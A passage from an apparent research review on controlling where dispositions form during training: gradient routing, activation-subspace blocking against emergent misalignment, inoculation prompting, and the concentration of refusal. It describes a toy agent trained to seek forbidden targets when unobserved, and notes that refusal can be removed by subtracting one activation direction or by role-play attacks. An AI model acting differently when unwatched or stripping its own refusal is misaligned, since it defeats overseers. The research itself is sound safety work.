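| Labelled as the unwanted topic | Active | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled as other topics | Set to zero | All other weights |
| Unlabelled | Active | All weights |

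The training in the second row teaches the model to work without the reserved weights, so setting them to zero afterwards does less harm. The main test used a model with 254 million weights, trained on Wikipedia, with one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each layer reserved for biology.

After the deletion, Shilov and colleagues tried to restore the model's knowledge of biology with further training. The model took 350 steps to reach the level of an ordinary model, as did a model that had never read the articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. A model that had missed only the biology articles took 325 steps, and one treated with RMU, a method that removes knowledge after training, took 50. The model relearned biology about as slowly as those trained without the articles, which suggests that the deleted weights had held nearly all of its biology knowledge.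 The drawback was that the model needed about 5% to 6% more computation to learn other subjects equally well.

Absorption also made the method tolerant of missing labels. In a smaller experiment on removing Spanish, training included 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. The remaining weights learned about as much Spanish from them as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens.

### From knowledge to dispositions

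These tests of language models all concerned knowledge (virology, biology and Spanish). Cloud and colleagues tested behaviour only in a toy game, in which an agent on a grid of 25 squares could walk to a diamond or a ghost. In some episodes the training program could not check which one the agent had reached, and the agent could see in advance whether a square would be checked. Ordinary training on these rewards taught the agent to avoid ghosts on squares that would be checked and to seek nearby ghosts on squares that would not.

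With gradient routing, checked visits to diamonds updated one module and checked visits to ghosts updated another, while unchecked episodes updated the network normally. When only the diamond module was used, the agent headed for diamonds even when nothing was checked. With 5% of squares open to checking, it did about as well as the other methods did with 30%. Seeking ghosts when unobserved is a disposition in the sense used here, but the agent was a tiny network with two modules built for the purpose.

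The method could be harder to apply to a chat model's dispositions because both language-model experiments trained models from scratch, whereas fine-tuning often adjusts mechanisms the base model already has. Routing the updates of a fine-tuning run would put the adjustment in a known place but wouldn't move the existing mechanisms. LoRA already does something similar, since deleting the added matrices undoes the whole run.

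The other difficulty is labelling the training data. A program can label an article as biology, but a single response often teaches both behaviour the developer wants and behaviour they don't. Every response in the insecure-code dataset teaches a style of programming and also, apparently, something about the author's intentions. Masks applied to whole examples cannot route these two lessons to different weights.

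### Blocking a persona in the activations

Nadaf instead tried to prevent emergent misalignment by removing a small subspace from a model's activity throughout fine-tuning. He found the subspace in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any misaligned training. The model first wrote an answer under a neutral prompt. It then read that answer twice, once after a description of the answer's author as dangerously reckless and once after a description of the author as cautious. Because the answer was identical, the difference in activity reflected the change in description.

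Nadaf did this for medicine, finance, sport and code, and kept the four strongest directions for each. The resulting subspaces overlapped by 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0008 expected by chance. A subspace built the same way from differences in writing style captured only 18% of what the four subspaces had in common, so style does not explain most of the overlap.

For the experiment, he extracted up to four such directions at each of layers 18, 24 and 30 and removed them from the residual stream h on every training step:

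h′ = h − Q Qᵀh

The columns of Q are the directions to remove. With a single direction q, the formula subtracts (q · h) q, so a stream with a component of 3 along q ends up with a component of 0. It also stops the gradient from passing back along q, so increasing the model's activity along q at those layers does not lower the training loss. Nadaf switched the projection off before testing, so the results reflect what the weights had learned.

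He also applied the block to the weights by removing the same subspace from the gradient of the matrices that write to the residual stream. All the runs below used risky financial advice. The last column gives the share of answers in the model's own domain that showed the trained bad habit.

| Training run | Broad misalignment | Trained habit |
|---|---|---|
| Seven types of matrix, no block | 27.7% | 90.2% |
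| Subspace removed from activations | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Random subspace removed from activations | 27.5% | 89.4% |
| Two types of matrix, no block | 26.7% | 80.1% |
| Subspace removed from weight gradient | 26.6% | 81.9% |
| Only the subspace part of the gradient kept | 11.5% | 50.7% |

The activation block prevented all measured misalignment, and the rate was still only 0.02% after a second pass through the data. Adding the leading directions to the original model produced misaligned answers, and stronger additions produced more of them, up to 45.4%, while nearly all answers stayed coherent. Removing the subspace from an already misaligned model as it generated answers eliminated only about a third of the misalignment. The subspace thus mattered more for forming the disposition than for expressing it later.

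But the model also failed to learn what the dataset taught. Nadaf had required the trained habit to stay within 5 points of its usual rate, and it fell by 90 points. Part of this drop comes from how the habit was measured. The same alignment score defines both columns, so anything that makes all answers more aligned also lowers the habit's rate. Giving reckless financial advice may also be an instance of the disposition that the block prevented.

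The model may instead have learned to give bad advice, but only while the projection alters its internal activity. Switching the projection off would then restore activity that favours careful answers. Measuring the model's financial advice with the projection left on would help distinguish the two explanations.

The random control is also imperfect because it matches the number of directions removed but not how much the model uses them. A random subspace of a 5,120-dimensional stream carries little activity. A better control would remove directions that the model uses as heavily as the targeted ones, but for something else.

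### Why the same block failed in the weights

The second and fifth rows of the table are compatible because fine-tuning can produce activity along q by changing weights that don't themselves write along q. Misalignment can therefore need activity along q and still develop when the weights are prevented from learning to write along q.

Suppose a neuron in the base model already writes q to the residual stream, and its activation is max(0, k · x). For a typical prompt, k · x is 0.1. Fine-tuning changes an earlier layer so that it adds a vector w, which is perpendicular to q but has k · w = 1. The neuron's activation rises to 1.1, and the stream's component along q rises by 1. A filter that removes the q component from weight gradients doesn't block this change, because w has no component along q. A projection applied to the activations after the neuron removes its full contribution of 1.1 along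 q, whichever weights caused it.

Nadaf interprets the results similarly, though he did not trace such a pathway. He measured the weight changes in published misaligned models and found that the part in the persona subspace made up about 0.3% of their total size. This supports his interpretation, since removing so small a part would be expected to do little. In another test, he edited the subspace out of a finished model's weights. After the edit, an added vector of the same strength as before was enough to bring misalignment back, and about 97% of the subspace had re-formed in the model's activity.

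However, the activation runs trained seven types of matrix in each layer and the weight runs only two, so each result has to be compared with its own control. The fall from 27.7% to 0.0% and the lack of change from 26.7% to 26.6% are both valid results, but the difference between them may not be due only to where the block was applied. Running the activation block on the two-matrix set-up would allow a matched comparison.

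A different weight constraint reduced misaligned answers only slightly, from 22.6% to 20.9%. Nadaf found eight directions that the weight changes of misaligned models had in common and prevented a new fine-tuning run from writing along them. The constraint also made the model much worse at depicting a bad character on request.

### How much room training has

Whether training uses such a persona may depend on how freely it can change the weights. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code. With LoRA, broad misalignment fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. With full fine-tuning on the same data, it was about 0.3%. They suggest that a low-rank update has too little capacity to build a dedicated mechanism for insecure code, so it uses a general persona that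 already exists.

This does not carry over well to other model sizes or datasets, which limits its use as a simple control for developers. The smaller 7B and 14B models showed little misalignment at any rank. With bad medical advice, the 32B model became broadly misaligned after both full fine-tuning (22%) and LoRA (25%). The answers in that dataset state the harm openly, and a general willingness to give harmful advice may be the most direct way to fit them.

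### Supplying the habit during training

Inoculation prompting changes the training prompt rather than directly editing the weights or activations. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) add an instruction asking for the unwanted trait to the training examples, then leave it out when the model is in use. They trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals.

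They propose that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, which weakens the pressure on the weights to produce it. If a model gives the next training token probability p, the gradient pushes that token's score up with strength 1 − p. For the first word of a Spanish answer, p might be 0.02 without the instruction and 0.95 with it, so the push falls from 0.98 to 0.05. Capital letters are as surprising as before, so the model still learns them.

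The same method, with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in the training prompt, sharply reduced emergent misalignment in models trained on insecure code, on cheating at tasks and on odd aesthetic tastes. All three kinds of model still showed the narrow behaviour without the instruction. For insecure code, Drake and Eberstadt saw misalignment fall from 4.75% to 0.0%, while the coherence of the model's code rose from 65% to 87%. Tan and colleagues point out that Betley and colleagues' control, in which users asked for insecure code to use in teaching, may have worked in the same way.

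Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, is closer to Nadaf's block. It projects directions out of the activations during fine-tuning but not when the model is used. Researchers choose the directions from principal components or sparse autoencoder features that they interpret as relevant to the unwanted behaviour. According to Drake and Eberstadt, the method reduced misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in a 32-billion-weight Qwen coding model and about sixfold in a 24-billion-weight Mistral model. One practical drawback, Nadaf notes, is that someone must first train a misaligned model to find the directions, whereas his subspace comes from the original model.

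A simple calculation helps to compare these methods with one that backfired. Suppose the training data call for a persona signal of 1, and the base model's signal is 0:

| During training | Weights learn to add | Signal in use |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1 | 1 |
| A prompt supplies 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| A projection holds the signal at 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A steering vector subtracts 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

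The method in the last row pushes the model away from misalignment throughout training, but the weights learn to compensate for the push, and the compensation remains when the push stops. When Drake and Eberstadt trained models on bad medical advice, steering away from the persona during full fine-tuning raised misalignment from about 19% to 28% in the 32B model and from about 24% to 50% in a 7B model. Steering along random directions did not raise it.

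The calculation leaves out other ways to fit the data. Nadaf cites two attempts to penalise a trait's direction or features instead of removing them completely. In one, training represented the trait along other directions, and in the other, misalignment returned during a second pass through the data.

After inoculation, some prompts can still bring out the trait. Tan and colleagues found that a system prompt about the model's code writing could bring out misalignment, even though the prompt had not appeared in training and did not ask for misalignment. Inoculation therefore seems to make a disposition conditional on context more than it prevents the model from acquiring it. It also had an unexplained side effect in GPT-4.1, where inoculating against Spanish made the model learn capitals less well, but this did not happen in Qwen2.5-7B.

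### Tokens that every example shares

Another explanation is the piggyback hypothesis of Zhao, Wu and colleagues, which holds that a habit spreads to unrelated questions through tokens common to all the training examples, such as the markers around a user's message. The hypothesis also fits their finding that habits learned under some system prompts stayed largely confined to those prompts.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect support. Fine-tuning shifted activity in similar ways on training prompts and on unrelated test prompts. The shifts were more similar when the two sets of prompts overlapped more in their activity at the last token. This is only a correlation, and either shared meaning or shared formatting could produce it.

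One of Tan and colleagues' controls is evidence against the simplest version of this account, in which inoculation works because it adds tokens that are always present in training and absent afterwards, so that the habit comes to depend on them. They put a meaningless trigger string in the system prompt of every insecure-code example, and the model still became broadly misaligned when the string was absent. A prompt that described the model as a code writer without mentioning flaws also failed to prevent this. The ordinary markers were present in all these examples too, so the habit could have come to depend on any of several constant tokens, and the meaning of the prompt seems to have affected which ones it did depend on.

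Training only under an unusual system prompt would tend to confine everything the examples teach to that prompt, including behaviour the developer wants elsewhere. An inoculation prompt targets one trait, and the other traits in the examples can still appear under other prompts.

### Easy to edit and easy to lose

If developers can influence where a disposition forms, they must decide how concentrated it should be. A small, separate set of weights is best for an unwanted disposition because someone can then delete it. But storing a wanted disposition, such as refusing dangerous requests, in the same way makes it easier for an attacker to remove or for someone editing the model carelessly to damage.

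In a 2026 comparison, researchers studied this trade-off for refusal by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B on matched data in three ways: ordinary supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning with written reasoning, and ORPO, a preference method that needs no separate reference model. No method met all three of their goals, which were to spread refusal over many components, to be able to strengthen it without loss of general ability, and to be able to correct it through small edits.

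ORPO produced the best refusal behaviour but spread it too widely for small edits to correct. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning needed the fewest resources, but the researchers judged its refusal too concentrated, and in Llama and Gemma it was especially vulnerable to attacks such as role-play. Training on reasoning allowed some correction but made answers longer. Strengthening refusal with a steering vector hardly affected Gemma's general knowledge, but at the highest strength it reduced Llama's accuracy from around 30% to between 0% and 4%, regardless of the training method.

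The evidence that concentration causes the vulnerability is weak. Each type of attack had only 60 test prompts per model, and the researchers are inconsistent about whether refusal in Qwen depends mainly on attention heads or on MLPs. Concentration also did not make editing easy, since a component can dominate a behaviour and still be needed for fluent text. In the supervised Llama model, where a single attention head had the largest effect, editing one component reduced the output to a repeated word.

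To be correctable, a disposition must therefore be separate from what developers want to keep, as well as concentrated in the weights. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) applies selective gradient masking for different fractions of training, which separates biology from other knowledge to different degrees. As its title states, unlearning does more collateral damage when the two are entangled. The same problem arose in the pruning experiments on sycophancy, where many of the weights that made models give way to users also helped them accept valid corrections. Masking might separate these two behaviours if developers could label examples of each, but nobody has shown this for a disposition.

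Spreading a wanted disposition over many components also gives it only limited protection. Damaging one component then has little effect, but if all the components write along the same direction in the residual stream, an attacker who can modify the activations needs to subtract only that direction to remove the disposition. The behaviour would have to depend on many directions as well as many components to be well protected against someone with access to the weights, and this would also make it harder for the developer to correct.

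With selective gradient masking, developers can reserve some weights for an unwanted capability. Shilov and colleagues point out that one training run then yields two models, a complete one for trusted users and one with those weights deleted for everyone else. Developers have to delete the weights from the public version rather than switch them off, because anyone who receives the model could switch them back on.
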